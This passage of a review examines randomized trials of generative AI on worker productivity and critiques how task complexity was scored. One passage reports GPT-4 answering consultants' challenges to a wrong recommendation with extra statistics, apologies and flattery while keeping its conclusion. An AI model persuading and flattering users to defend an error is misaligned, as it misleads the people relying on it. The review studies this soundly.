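Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain the peak in the middle by what agents already knew and what the training data covered. Even a new agent can handle a common problem, such as a password reset, without help. A moderately rare problem may be new to the agent but appear often enough in the training data for the tool to make a good suggestion. For the rarest problems, the data can be so thin that the tool suggests nothing. A second analysis supports this explanation. Among topics that were equally common overall, the tool reduced the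 time spent by 15% on those the agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent had met most often.

The table suggests that the rarer problems were not more complex, since they do not appear to have taken longer to solve. Dividing the minutes saved by the percentages implies that chats without AI took roughly 45 minutes on the most common topics, 39 on the moderately rare ones and 36 on the rarest. This pattern fits better with the argument about how much room a worker has to improve than with any argument about the task itself.

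### Arithmetic with GPT-3.5

People can do worse with AI even on a task that is simple by every criterion in the rubric. In *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block*, Kim and Moon (2024) gave 349 students in South Korea two 20-minute tests in autumn 2023. Everyone took a reading and writing test and was randomly assigned a second test in either mathematics or computational thinking, which involved tasks such as completing a flowchart. The researchers told about half of the students to actively use ChatGPT, again with GPT-3.5. The others could search the internet but not use ChatGPT.

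The students with ChatGPT scored significantly lower in mathematics (p = 0.002). Average scores on the other two tests did not differ significantly. In one mathematics question, students had to find the largest number of fruit someone could have bought for exactly 6,600 won, with kiwis at 300 won, apples at 700, and more than one of each. The answer is 18 (15 kiwis and 3 apples). The question is unambiguous and needs no specialist knowledge or background documents.

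GPT-3.5 was unreliable at such problems. Kim and Moon entered one of their questions twice on the same day and got one wrong answer and one right one, both well presented. They argue that students who were weak at mathematics couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible, but they infer it from the scores and this example, and did not track which answers students checked. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so the experiment is no longer a guide to how AI affects school mathematics. But GPT-3.5 raised professionals' grades for writing and lowered students' scores for arithmetic, even though both tasks count as simple under the rubric.

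Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give Kim and Moon's tasks a complexity score of zero, but they describe the drop in mathematics as what happens on "more complex problem-solving tasks". This relabels the task after the result is known, which scoring tasks in advance was meant to prevent.

The computational thinking test poses a different problem for the idea that AI works best on simple tasks. Students could not just copy its questions into ChatGPT, because many involved filling gaps in a set of instructions or a diagram. Kim and Moon confirmed that ChatGPT could answer the questions correctly with suitable prompts, but only 6.8% of the ChatGPT group said they had reworded a question, checked the answer and then submitted it. So a task with a complexity score of zero may still need careful prompting, contrary to the review's assumption that users immediately know what to ask.

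### A business problem with GPT-4.1

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a newer model with a wider range of people. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria or a food delivery service, with an attached report containing text, a figure and a table. Participants had to answer three questions diagnosing the problem and then propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that already had the report.

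The task does not appear among the review's published examples, but the rubric is easy to apply:

- Knowledge: no. The email and report contained everything participants needed.
- Goal definition: probably no. The problem had a definite root cause and the boss asked specific questions, although more than one solution could earn full marks.
- Interdependence: probably no. A solution that missed the root cause scored zero, but participants kept any marks for diagnosis and writing.
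- Resources and context: yes, since they had to combine several sources of information.

The task gets one "yes", so it counts as simple. A more lenient scorer could answer "yes" to both doubtful questions and call it complex.

AI raised scores by 1.24 SD among less educated participants and by 0.83 SD among more educated ones, who had completed at least half of a degree or other course after secondary school. All differences are in SDs of the less educated control group. The more educated participants scored 0.55 SD higher than the less educated without AI and 0.14 SD higher with it, so AI closed about 75% of the gap. An AI model graded the answers and might have favoured AI-written text, but two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand and their marks agreed closely.

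The time savings were small by comparison. Both control groups took between 10 and 11 minutes, and AI saved the less educated participants about 1 minute (9%) and the others about 1.5 minutes (15%). Measuring only time would have understated the benefit of AI, because its main effect was on the quality of the answers.

Everyone faced the same kind of task, so the difference between the groups is also evidence about difficulty. The less educated participants found the task harder and gained more from AI, as we would expect if harder work leaves more room for help. A ceiling on scores may explain some of the difference in gains, since 21% of the more educated participants with AI scored close to full marks, compared with 13% of the less educated. A task can also be hard for a particular person without being complex.

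Much as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, most people handed the writing over to the assistant. Among those who used it, 64% pasted its text in full, and they sent it only about three messages on average. People who sought its help with most of the task did equally well whether they spent more or less time than the median participant. But when everyone later answered questions about the same problem without AI, the slower of these heavy users scored 0.67 SD higher than the faster ones. Participants chose how long to spend, so other differences between them could explain part of this gap.

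### The review's verdict across studies

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that AI often saves 20–55% of the time on simple writing and coding tasks. Savings are smaller or absent when people classify images, and radiologists who received AI predictions took longer over their X-rays. They also find gains in speed and quality on complex tasks. Law students saved between 12% and 37% of their time, depending on the task and the tool, and graduate students writing policy memos saved 64.5%. The savings on simple and complex tasks overlap so much that knowing which kind a task is would hardly help predict the time saved.

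They think ambiguity matters more than complexity. In their view, structured tasks benefit most consistently, while results on ambiguous tasks depend more on the user's skill and strategy. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Goal ambiguity makes up a quarter of their complexity score, so it is hard to compare ambiguity with complexity. The consulting experiment also fits the hypothesis poorly, because AI improved work on the open-ended product task and reduced accuracy on the task with a correct answer.

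A comparison between studies has a more basic problem, which is visible even among the four in this section:

| Study | People | AI tool | Control group | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Professionals recruited online | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | No ChatGPT offered | 40% less time, grades up 0.45 SD |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support agents at work | Custom tool (GPT-3) | Agents without the tool | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
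| Kim and Moon | University students | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Internet search allowed | Lower mathematics scores |
| Cruces and colleagues | Adults aged 25 to 45 | Built-in assistant (GPT-4.1) | No AI | 9–15% less time, scores up 0.83–1.24 SD |

All four trials tested tasks that count as simple, yet their results range from harm to very large gains. The two best-known results are further apart than they look, because one measures productivity and the other measures time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that their 15% productivity gain would let the company handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours, less than a third of the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang. The gap could come from the older model, the agents' experience, the need to keep pace with a live customer, or the work itself. A trial of a complex task would differ from each of these four in several of these ways,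 as well as in complexity.

The review covers too few complex-task trials for such differences to cancel out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe four in controlled settings, and later count five out of 18. The one that found the 64.5% saving had only 27 participants. Another, by Haslberger and colleagues, avoids most of these problems by giving the same people all three of its tasks.

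## Three tasks of rising difficulty given to British adults

Haslberger and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT helps people more as tasks get harder, using three short tasks they had ranked by difficulty beforehand. ChatGPT raised grades most on the task ranked hardest and least on the one ranked in the middle, so the gains did not consistently increase with ranked difficulty.

### An email, two articles and a passage about pollen

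The polling company YouGov ran the experiment online in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults, all of whom already had a ChatGPT account. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) explain in *Rage Against the Machine?*, a companion paper on the same experiment, that they could not embed the chatbot in the survey at the time, so participants had to open it separately. About 70% of participants were on a mobile device. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it.

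The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT. They told the other 537 not to, and warned them that breaking this rule could get them excluded from the survey. The top tenth of each group earned a bonus worth half the participation fee. The tasks came in order of increasing difficulty:

- Email: improve a restaurant owner's harsh, error-filled message to a manager called Lars, who had been struggling to schedule shifts.
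- Assessment: read two articles of about 500 words each, one for and one against a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and explain in at most 200 words which was more convincing.
- Comprehension: read a passage on how fossil pollen reveals what grew in Ireland centuries ago, and complete three sentences about its content and argument.

GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria. The preregistered prediction was that the gap in grades would widen from each task to the next.

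### The middle task gained least

| | Email | Assessment | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, control group | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Gain with ChatGPT, in points | 0.84 | 0.43 | 1.35 |
| Gain with ChatGPT, in SDs | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Average time, control group | 304 seconds | 356 seconds | 317 seconds |
| Time saved with ChatGPT | 89 seconds (29%) | 157 seconds (44%) | 64 seconds (20%) |

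The gain was smallest on the assessment, the middle task, and the dip is too large to attribute to chance. The gain on the assessment was 0.41 points smaller than on the email, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.10 for that difference. The gain on comprehension was 0.51 points larger than on the email, with a standard error of about 0.11. The choice of scale doesn't matter much here either. The published SD figures divide by the spread of grades across both groups together, which ChatGPT had widened. Dividing by the control group's spread instead gives gains of about 0.71 SD on the email, 0.50 SD on the assessment and 1.33 SD on comprehension, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

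So the prediction failed between the first and second tasks but held between the second and third. Haslberger and colleagues call this mixed evidence in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they report greater benefits in "more complex and less ambiguous tasks", a description that fits only the comprehension task.

Why did comprehension gain so much? People in the encouraged group who said they had used ChatGPT averaged 4.2 on the email and 4.0 on comprehension, so the difficult passage hardly lowered their grades. People in the control group did much worse on it than on the email. This is the pattern that the original prediction assumed. But the same users averaged only 3.1 on the assessment. (These averages are less reliable than the main results, because people chose whether to follow the encouragement.)

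The gains look different as a share of the room for improvement. ChatGPT closed 44% of the gap between the control group's average and full marks on the email, 45% on comprehension and 17% on the assessment. By this measure, the easiest and hardest tasks showed nearly the same gain, and only the assessment result needs a special explanation. At least half of the encouraged group got full marks on the email, so a stricter grading scale might have shown a larger gain on that task.

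Differences in chatbot use between the tasks cannot explain the pattern. In the encouraged group, 74% reported using AI for the email, 72% for the assessment and 69% for the comprehension task, compared with 6–8% of the control group.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite larger time savings, of 134, 235 and 101 seconds, from the paper's 2025 version. These equal the 2023 savings divided by the gap in AI use between the groups. For the email, for example, 89 ÷ (0.742 − 0.076) is 134. The larger figures therefore appear to estimate the time saved by people who used ChatGPT because of the encouragement, while the 2023 figures are intention-to-treat effects. The larger figures are not directly comparable with the gains of 0.61, 0.41 and 0.92 SD, which include people who ignored the instructions. In the 2025 version, the gains in quality were still largest for comprehension and smallest for the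 assessment.

### Ambiguity as the explanation

Haslberger and colleagues attribute the weak result on the assessment to ambiguity. Participants had to make a judgement and were told there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers argue that ChatGPT performs poorly on such tasks and that participants found it hard to convey to it what the task required. A task that is easier for people may therefore be harder to prompt for. Comprehension had the clearest goal, the email probably the next clearest and the assessment the least clear, and the gains followed the same order.

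They acknowledge that they did not preregister this explanation. It emerged from the results, and three tasks are very few to test it on. Any characteristic that ranks three tasks has a one-in-six chance of matching the order of the gains by accident, and the tasks differed in many ways. The companion paper lists the skills that each task was meant to test: professional communication and spelling for the email, weighing conflicting information for the assessment, and precision for comprehension. The assessment also had the most text to read.

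The ambiguity may have come more specifically from a mismatch between the instructions and the grading scheme. Participants were asked to explain why one article was more convincing than the other. But full marks required appraising the strengths and weaknesses of both articles, and an answer that discussed only the strengths of one could get no more than 3. Participants could not pass this requirement on to ChatGPT because nobody had told them about it. Pasting in the instructions would have fully specified the comprehension task, but not this one. If this mismatch was the problem, a sentence explaining the criteria might have removed much of it without making the task any less complex.

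Haslberger and colleagues also suggest that ambiguous tasks demand more skill at prompting. One piece of evidence is that ChatGPT made grades on the assessment more unequal relative to their average, and grades on the other two tasks slightly less unequal. In absolute terms, though, the spread grew on all three tasks, most of all on comprehension, where the standard deviation rose from 1.0 to 1.6. We would expect some of that increase from mixing people who used the chatbot with people who didn't.

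Comparisons between groups of workers give little support to the idea that the assessment demanded unusual skill. If it had, professionals and managers might have gained more from ChatGPT on it than other workers did. They gained only 0.05 points more, with a standard error of 0.14, and people with degrees gained 0.01 points more than people without. Age mattered less on the assessment than on the other tasks, which is not what this idea would suggest. People over 50 gained about 0.4 points less than those aged 35 or under on the email and 0.5 less on comprehension, but only 0.1 less on the assessment, a difference well within the range of chance. Much of the age gap may reflect use, since only about half of the older people in the encouraged group used AI. However, neither occupation nor age measures prompting skill directly. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the 2025 version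 reports that inequality on the assessment rose particularly among people with less experience of AI, which fits the idea better.

A cleaner test could have given all participants the same two articles, then asked some to answer factual questions about them and others to judge which was more convincing. Because everyone would read the same material, a difference in gains would be much easier to attribute to the clarity of the goal.

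### Speed at the expense of quality

Haslberger and colleagues' second explanation is that users may have had to choose between finishing sooner and answering better, and favoured speed more on some tasks than on others. The more time ChatGPT saved on a task, the less it improved grades. It saved the most time on the assessment and the least on comprehension.

The completion times make this plausible for the assessment. Half of the encouraged group finished it in about 132 seconds or less. The two articles total about 1,000 words, which take around four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so many of these people cannot have read both carefully. They probably gave the articles to ChatGPT and submitted what it wrote. Someone who hasn't read the articles would struggle to notice that an appraisal of them is thin. Participants could take the same shortcut on the pollen passage, but it would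 have saved less time because the passage was shorter and they had three answers to fill in.

If people were giving up quality for speed, slower users should have got better grades. In the control group, people who spent longer on a task did tend to do better, up to about ten minutes. In the encouraged group, the relationship was negative from the start or turned negative sooner. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that slow users may have struggled with the chatbot, or made its answers worse by trying to improve them. Many of the slower people in that group probably didn't use it at all. Because people chose how long to spend, these comparisons can't show whether they gave up quality for speed. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of the ChatGPT users a minimum time for each task.

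The possible trade-off also makes it harder to say which task benefited most overall. Dividing the average grade by the average time gives a crude measure of output per minute. ChatGPT raised it by 80% on the email, 111% on the assessment and 108% on comprehension, so both of the harder tasks gained more than the easy one. If the grades ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the increases would be 99%, 133% and 189%, and the preregistered prediction would look correct. The measure is flawed because it depends on this arbitrary choice of scale and treats halving the time spent on a poor answer as equivalent to doubling its grade, which few employers would accept. Still, these results mean that the failure of the prediction is a finding about quality alone.

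### The ranking, the grader and the exam passage

The grading criteria may have produced much of the apparent difference in difficulty between the tasks. The control group's average grade fell from 3.1 on the first task to 2.4 on the second and 2.0 on the third, but the scales also gave weak answers a lower grade on each successive task. Returning the email unchanged earned a 3, because the scale measured improvement on the draft. An unsupported opinion about the two articles earned a 2, and a wrong answer about the pollen passage earned a 1.

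Participants were also most familiar with tasks like the email and least familiar with tasks like comprehension, which supports the ranking, although an unfamiliar task need not be complex. However, the control group took longest on the assessment, which suggests that it was harder than comprehension. The prediction would still fail if those two tasks were swapped, because the gains would rise from the email to comprehension and then fall on the assessment.

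GPT-4's grades matched human grades more closely on the comprehension task than on the email or the assessment. Two of the researchers each graded 100 answers to check GPT-4's grading, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. On comprehension, GPT-4's grades matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other (0.94 and 0.89, against 0.87). The match with GPT-4 was weaker on the email (0.70 and 0.66, against 0.85) and the assessment (0.72 and 0.77, against 0.91). Random grading errors widen the spread of scores without changing the average gain in points, so they make the gains on these two tasks look smaller in standard deviations.

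A bias towards text written by ChatGPT would be more serious, because it could raise GPT-4's scores for tone or reasoning more than its scores for comprehension answers, which it compared with a supplied solution. The true gains on the email and the assessment would then be smaller, and the gain on comprehension would exceed them by even more.

The choice of passage could have exaggerated ChatGPT's benefit on the comprehension task. Haslberger and colleagues adapted the text and questions from a published practice paper for the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT's training data may have included the paper and discussions of its answers, which would have given it an advantage it would lack on a new document at work. Turning the exam's questions into sentences to complete made simple recall less useful, but probably didn't eliminate the risk. The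 newspaper articles on basic income may also have been in the training data, but the task based on them had no correct answer to recall.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or fatigue may also have increased the gain on comprehension, the third task. By then, people in the encouraged group had used ChatGPT twice and may have become better at it, while those working unaided may have grown tired.

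The chatbot is long out of date. Only 16% of the account holders from whom YouGov drew its sample had paid accounts, so most participants probably used the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5. A newer model might infer from the assessment's instructions that a good answer weighs both articles, which would narrow the gap between the tasks. It could add little to the email grades, which were already near the top of the scale. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since designed a randomised pilot with a model from early 2025, using general work tasks that need no specialist knowledge. However, the pilot is mainly meant to measure how much AI raises productivity overall, rather than how the gain changes with complexity.

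The hardest of the three tasks took people only about five minutes, and everything they needed was on the screen. The experiment varied the difficulty of the text and the clarity of the question about it. No task drew on a company's records or had steps that an earlier mistake would spoil. Those features could reduce AI's usefulness even if a difficult text does not.

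## Consulting tasks that GPT-4 could and could not do

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of an experiment on management consultants that involved both company records and interdependent steps. In May and June 2023, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) each did one of two assignments, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 greatly improved the work on one assignment but made wrong answers more common on the other.

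The researchers explain the contrast with the idea of a capability frontier, the boundary between tasks that a given AI model does well and tasks it does badly. They call this frontier jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. They preregistered the experiment's design and main analyses, but not this idea.

### A new shoe and three clothing brands

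The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to develop a new product and 373 to solve a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. For the main task, the researchers randomly divided the consultants on each assignment into three groups: a control group without AI, a group with GPT-4, and a group with GPT-4 and about 30 minutes of training in how to prompt it. About 98% of the people with access to GPT-4 used it, so the intention-to-treat effects are close to the effects of using it. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because taking part counted towards their bonuses and their supervisors heard who had finished in the top 20%.

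In the product assignment, consultants imagined working for a footwear company and had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions. They proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, picked the best one and described a prototype. They then divided the market into segments, wrote slogans, planned a focus group and drafted a press release. For the last question, they had to outline a 2,500-word article about the whole process. Business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

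The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note recommending one brand to invest in for revenue growth and suggesting ways to improve that brand. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details needed to interpret the figures correctly. The researchers designed and pretested the case so that GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand if someone just pasted in all the material.

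### Better product plans and worse advice

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product: questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product: time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: persuasiveness and coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
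| Brand case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

On the product assignment, GPT-4 raised grades by 30% without the overview and 34% with it, or 32% on average. (BCG's early account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), gives 40%.) The percentage depends heavily on the grader. When the researchers had GPT-4 grade the same answers, the gap between the groups shrank only slightly in points but fell to 17–19%, because GPT-4 gave the control group an average of 7.1, while human graders gave it 4.4.

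The gains are about three times the control group's SD, compared with 0.45 SD in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. Much of the difference arises because each consultant's grade is an average over as many as 18 answers, which evens out good and bad ones and leaves little spread between people. The improvement still seems real. Design students with footwear experience regraded the answers without knowing who had used AI, and found gains of 36% and 39%. The gains were 12% and 14% when design students rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas.

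GPT-4 also reduced the time consultants took to reach the last question by about 25%. This probably understates the time saved. The control group needed 84 of the 90 minutes on average and still left 18% of the questions unanswered, so many people must have run out of time.

On the brand case, 84% of recommendations were correct without GPT-4. That share fell by 14 percentage points with GPT-4 alone and by 24 points with GPT-4 and the overview, an average of 19 points. The paper's abstract describes GPT-4 users as 19% less likely to be correct, but a 19-point fall from 84% is a relative fall of 23%, which is the figure BCG gives.

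Consultants with GPT-4 also finished the case sooner, so their lower accuracy doesn't show up in the number of correct recommendations per hour. Dividing the averages in the table gives 1.3 to 1.4 for all three groups. But consultants made a wrong recommendation about once every four hours without AI, once every 105 minutes with GPT-4 and once every 65 minutes with the overview.

The errors also became harder to spot. Graders who did not know the right answer found the notes written with GPT-4 more persuasive and coherent than those written without it, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the notes by the quality of their arguments would have been more likely to approve a wrong recommendation.

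### Thirty minutes of training

The overview consisted of videos and documents about good prompting, a worked example and practice on the baseline task. It raised the average grade on the product assignment by just under 0.2 points, a small gain that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014 in the simplest analysis). It made no clear difference to speed or the number of questions answered.

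The training for the brand case showed consultants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily. Trained consultants still finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 without the training, and fewer of them chose the right brand. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident.

The evidence that training reduced accuracy is weak, because a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if training had no effect. But the trained group's accuracy was 24 points below the control group's, which is much stronger evidence that a general warning that did not identify which answers to distrust failed to protect people.

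### Copying a good draft and a bad one

On the product assignment, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues found that submissions ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality for every 10% by which they departed from GPT-4's draft. This is a correlation, and people who departed further from the draft may have differed in other ways. Noy and Zhang found only that editing made no detectable difference, whereas here it was associated with lower quality. GPT-4's draft was apparently already better than anything the average consultant could turn it into. The drawback appeared only across the whole group, whose ideas were 41% less diverse than the control group's.

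On the brand case, the draft usually contained the wrong recommendation, so accepting it meant accepting the error. The best evidence on how people worked comes from Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, who analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and the 244 consultants who had it for this case. They found three ways of working:

- 27% handed over the whole job and accepted the output with little or no editing.
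- 60% worked with GPT-4 throughout, splitting the problem into parts, questioning the answers and asking for revisions.
- 14% used GPT-4 only for particular jobs, such as learning about the industry or polishing their own text, and did the main analysis themselves.

The consultants who used GPT-4 sparingly were the most accurate. Those who iterated most with it wrote more persuasive notes than those who handed it the whole task, but its replies sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer. This is evidence against the view that complex tasks mainly require more rounds of prompting. However, the consultants chose how to work, so those who used GPT-4 sparingly may have been better analysts.

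The figures also suggest that GPT-4 was sometimes right. Of the 244 consultants, 65% chose the correct brand. If everyone who accepted the output had been wrong, 89% of the others would have had to be right, a higher rate than in the control group, which had no misleading advice.

Questioning GPT-4 was a poor way to find its mistakes. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 of these consultants who tried to check its recommendation in the chat. Its replies typically added more statistics to support the original answer. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. In the simple time account, these consultants spent time checking without much reducing the chance of an undetected error. Comparing the recommendation with the interview notes would have been a more independent check.

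### Were the assignments equally hard?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether AI will help with it. They designed the two assignments to be similarly complex, and senior BCG staff confirmed that both tested skills consultants need. But a grade of 4.4 out of 10 on one assignment and a success rate of 84% on the other don't show whether the two were equally difficult. If anything, the brand case looks easier, since most of the control group solved it with 22 minutes to spare.

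If the brand case was easier, AI had less room to help, because accuracy could rise by at most 16 points. That could explain a small gain but not a loss. The result still supports a modest claim, that AI can make professionals worse at a task most of them do well without help. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the benefit rises or falls with complexity, since it did not vary complexity on purpose.

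The two headline results also differ in what they measure, since one rates the quality of open-ended answers and the other checks whether a recommendation was correct. Graders scored the brand notes for persuasiveness and coherence on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4 raised those scores by 1.0 points without the overview and 1.5 with it, compared with gains of 1.3 and 1.5 on the product assignment. By this closer comparison, GPT-4 helped with the writing on both assignments, and its effects differed mainly in the analysis.

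The assignments also differed in how much planning they left to the consultant. The product assignment was long and its parts were linked, but the researchers had already split it into 18 requests, most of which anyone could paste into a chatbot. Splitting up a problem this way was the demanding part in the user studies that Simkute and colleagues reviewed. In the consulting experiment's pretests, straightforward prompts had also produced good answers to the product questions, whereas the researchers built the brand case so that pasting in the instructions would fail.

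In that sense the product assignment, unlike the brand case, was a series of single-step tasks. The researchers sorted the assignments by whether an obvious request worked, so the results were almost bound to fit the view that AI helps most when one obvious request is enough.

### One case, chosen because GPT-4 failed it

An experiment that selects a task because the AI model gets it wrong can show what happens when professionals receive convincing bad advice, but not how often complex work leads to such advice. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing that it was not easy to find a task that consultants did well but GPT-4 got wrong, because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable. This suggests that such tasks were already uncommon in 2023, at least among those that can be done in an hour and have a clear answer.

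The researchers acknowledge that including only one task that GPT-4 failed is a limitation. A different one might have produced a larger loss or none at all, depending on how easily people could see the mistake. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the brand case has a single correct answer. In the control group, 84% agreed with the official answer, which is evidence against his view, although people who share an employer and similar training may interpret such cases similarly.

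The researchers tested only the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, and later models can probably solve the case. Even GPT-4 could reach the right answer if a consultant prompted it to think the problem through, and later models such as o1-preview think problems through without being asked. GPT-5 also did far better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's GDPval tests. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to bring more tasks inside the frontier. The 19-point loss is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects this kind of analysis, although the way people respond to a fluent wrong answer may change more slowly.

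### Insurance reports at the Central Bank of Ireland

Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with GPT-4o, a later model, in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*. Their preregistered experiment was smaller, with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff chose one of two tasks, and the researchers then gave a random subset an AI application built for that task.

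In the Documents task, people answered 12 questions about an insurer's annual report on its finances and risks. For example, they had to describe how the insurer managed outsourcing. Two evaluators graded each answer from 0 to 4. In the Data task, people answered six questions by finding or calculating 40 values in a large insurance dataset. The control group worked from a PDF file in the first task and a spreadsheet with pivot tables in the second.

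| | Documents, no AI | Documents, AI | Data, no AI | Data, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.89 out of 4 | 2.21 out of 4 | 36.5 out of 40 | 32.3 out of 40 |
| Average time | 50 min | 33 min | 32.5 min | 33.5 min |

AI improved scores on the Documents task by 17% and reduced the time taken by 34%. On the Data task, it saved no time. It lowered scores on that task by only 12%, but the average number of wrong values more than doubled, from 3.5 to 7.7.

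Both tasks appear simple under the four-question rubric, although Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe them as complex. Neither required a background in insurance, the questions were separate, and most had definite answers. Only the rubric's question about the amount of material clearly gets a "yes". The contrast between the two tasks is hard to interpret because people with data skills tended to choose the Data task, which left AI less room to help. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the times are self-reported.

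Comparing questions within the Documents task avoids self-selection. AI raised the average score from 1.14 to 2.56 on a question about the responsibilities of the board and its committees, whose answer was in one section of the report. It lowered the average from 1.93 to 1.10 on a question about the firm's business model, which required information from throughout the report. The researchers conclude that AI helped more with less complex questions.

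Two examples chosen after the results came in are weak evidence for that conclusion. The question about the board was also flawed. It asked whether responsibilities were "clearly identified", so a quarter of the control group answered little more than yes or no and scored 0 or 1, while the AI application usually gave details. This question accounts for more than a third of AI's overall gain on the task. The control group also scored higher on the supposedly complex question than on the simple one. Scattered information may have been more of a problem for this application than for the people reading the report.

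The Data task had a very clear goal, but some errors came from prompts that left something out. One question was about the ratio of an insurer's capital to the amount regulators require, and some people omitted the word "ratio" and got the wrong figure. Others asked about twelve lines of business one at a time, although pasting in the original question would have produced all twelve values at once. On the questions the researchers examined, prompts closer to the original wording tended to earn higher scores.

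In both experiments, AI raised scores where the control group did poorly and lowered them where it did well:

| Assignment | Control group | Effect of AI | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG product assignment | 4.4 out of 10 | 30–34% higher | Judged quality |
| Central bank Documents task | 1.9 out of 4 | 17% higher | Judged quality |
| BCG brand case | 84% correct | 19 points lower | Right or wrong |
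| Central bank Data task | 91% correct | 12% lower | Right or wrong |

People who are already right 84% or 91% of the time will do worse on average if they defer too often to a less accurate assistant. But the scoring could also produce this pattern. Both gains were in judged quality, where fluent, detailed text can earn marks even if some of it is wrong, while both losses were on answers scored as right or wrong. The brand case was the only assignment scored both ways, and GPT-4 made those notes more persuasive but less often correct.

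## Analytical tasks compared with multi-step tasks that need other software

Many professional tasks involve finding information in long documents and moving it between programs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether AI helps less with such work than with tasks that people can do from a page of text. AI raised earnings per minute far more on the tasks that needed only the page. This is the clearest experimental support for the view that multi-step work gains less from AI, but much of the gap may come from the chatbots' inability to open files.

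### A steel supplier and a factory in Greece

Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. About 90% of applicants failed a screening survey, and 79% of the final participants had at least three years' experience in their field. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 models, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 (2023) to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025).

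Professionals with over five years' experience graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a grade of 2 or higher, and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher.

The nine tasks, three for each profession, took about 26 minutes on average. Merali classified five as "non-agentic", meaning mainly analysis or writing, and four as "agentic", meaning they required several steps with outside tools. The terms "analytical tasks" and "tool tasks" are clearer, because "agentic" usually describes an AI system.

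In one analytical task, a manager at a construction firm had to choose between three steel suppliers. The instructions gave each supplier's price per ton, on-time delivery record and payment terms. The cheapest supplier delivered only 90% of orders on time, and finishing the project late would bring heavy penalties. The manager wrote a 400–500-word memo justifying a choice. All the facts fitted on one page, so anyone could paste them into a chatbot.

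In one tool task, a consultant had to write a 500-word summary judging whether Greece was a good place for a textile factory. It had to include exact figures on topics such as older workers' participation in the labour force, bad bank loans and interest rates. Participants followed links to two International Monetary Fund (IMF) reports that contained these figures. Two other tool tasks also relied on IMF reports. In the fourth, managers had to produce a strategy document and a Gantt chart, a timeline of a project's steps that people usually make in a spreadsheet.

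### Dollars per minute

Merali's main measure, total earnings per minute, combines speed and quality. Suppose someone working without AI takes 25 minutes and gets a 4, earning $15, or $0.60 per minute. With AI, they take 20 minutes and get a 5, which crosses the bonus threshold and raises their pay to $30, or $1.50 per minute. Without the bonus, the 20% time saving would have raised earnings to only $0.75 per minute. Base earnings per minute exclude the bonus, so they reflect only speed.

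| Effect of AI | Analytical tasks | Tool tasks | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total earnings per minute | +$1.58 | +$0.34 | 0.043 |
| Base earnings per minute | +$0.83 | +$0.18 | 0.050 |
| Grade out of 7 | +0.82 | +0.27 | 0.11 |
| Minutes per task | −2.9 | −1.7 | about 0.8 |

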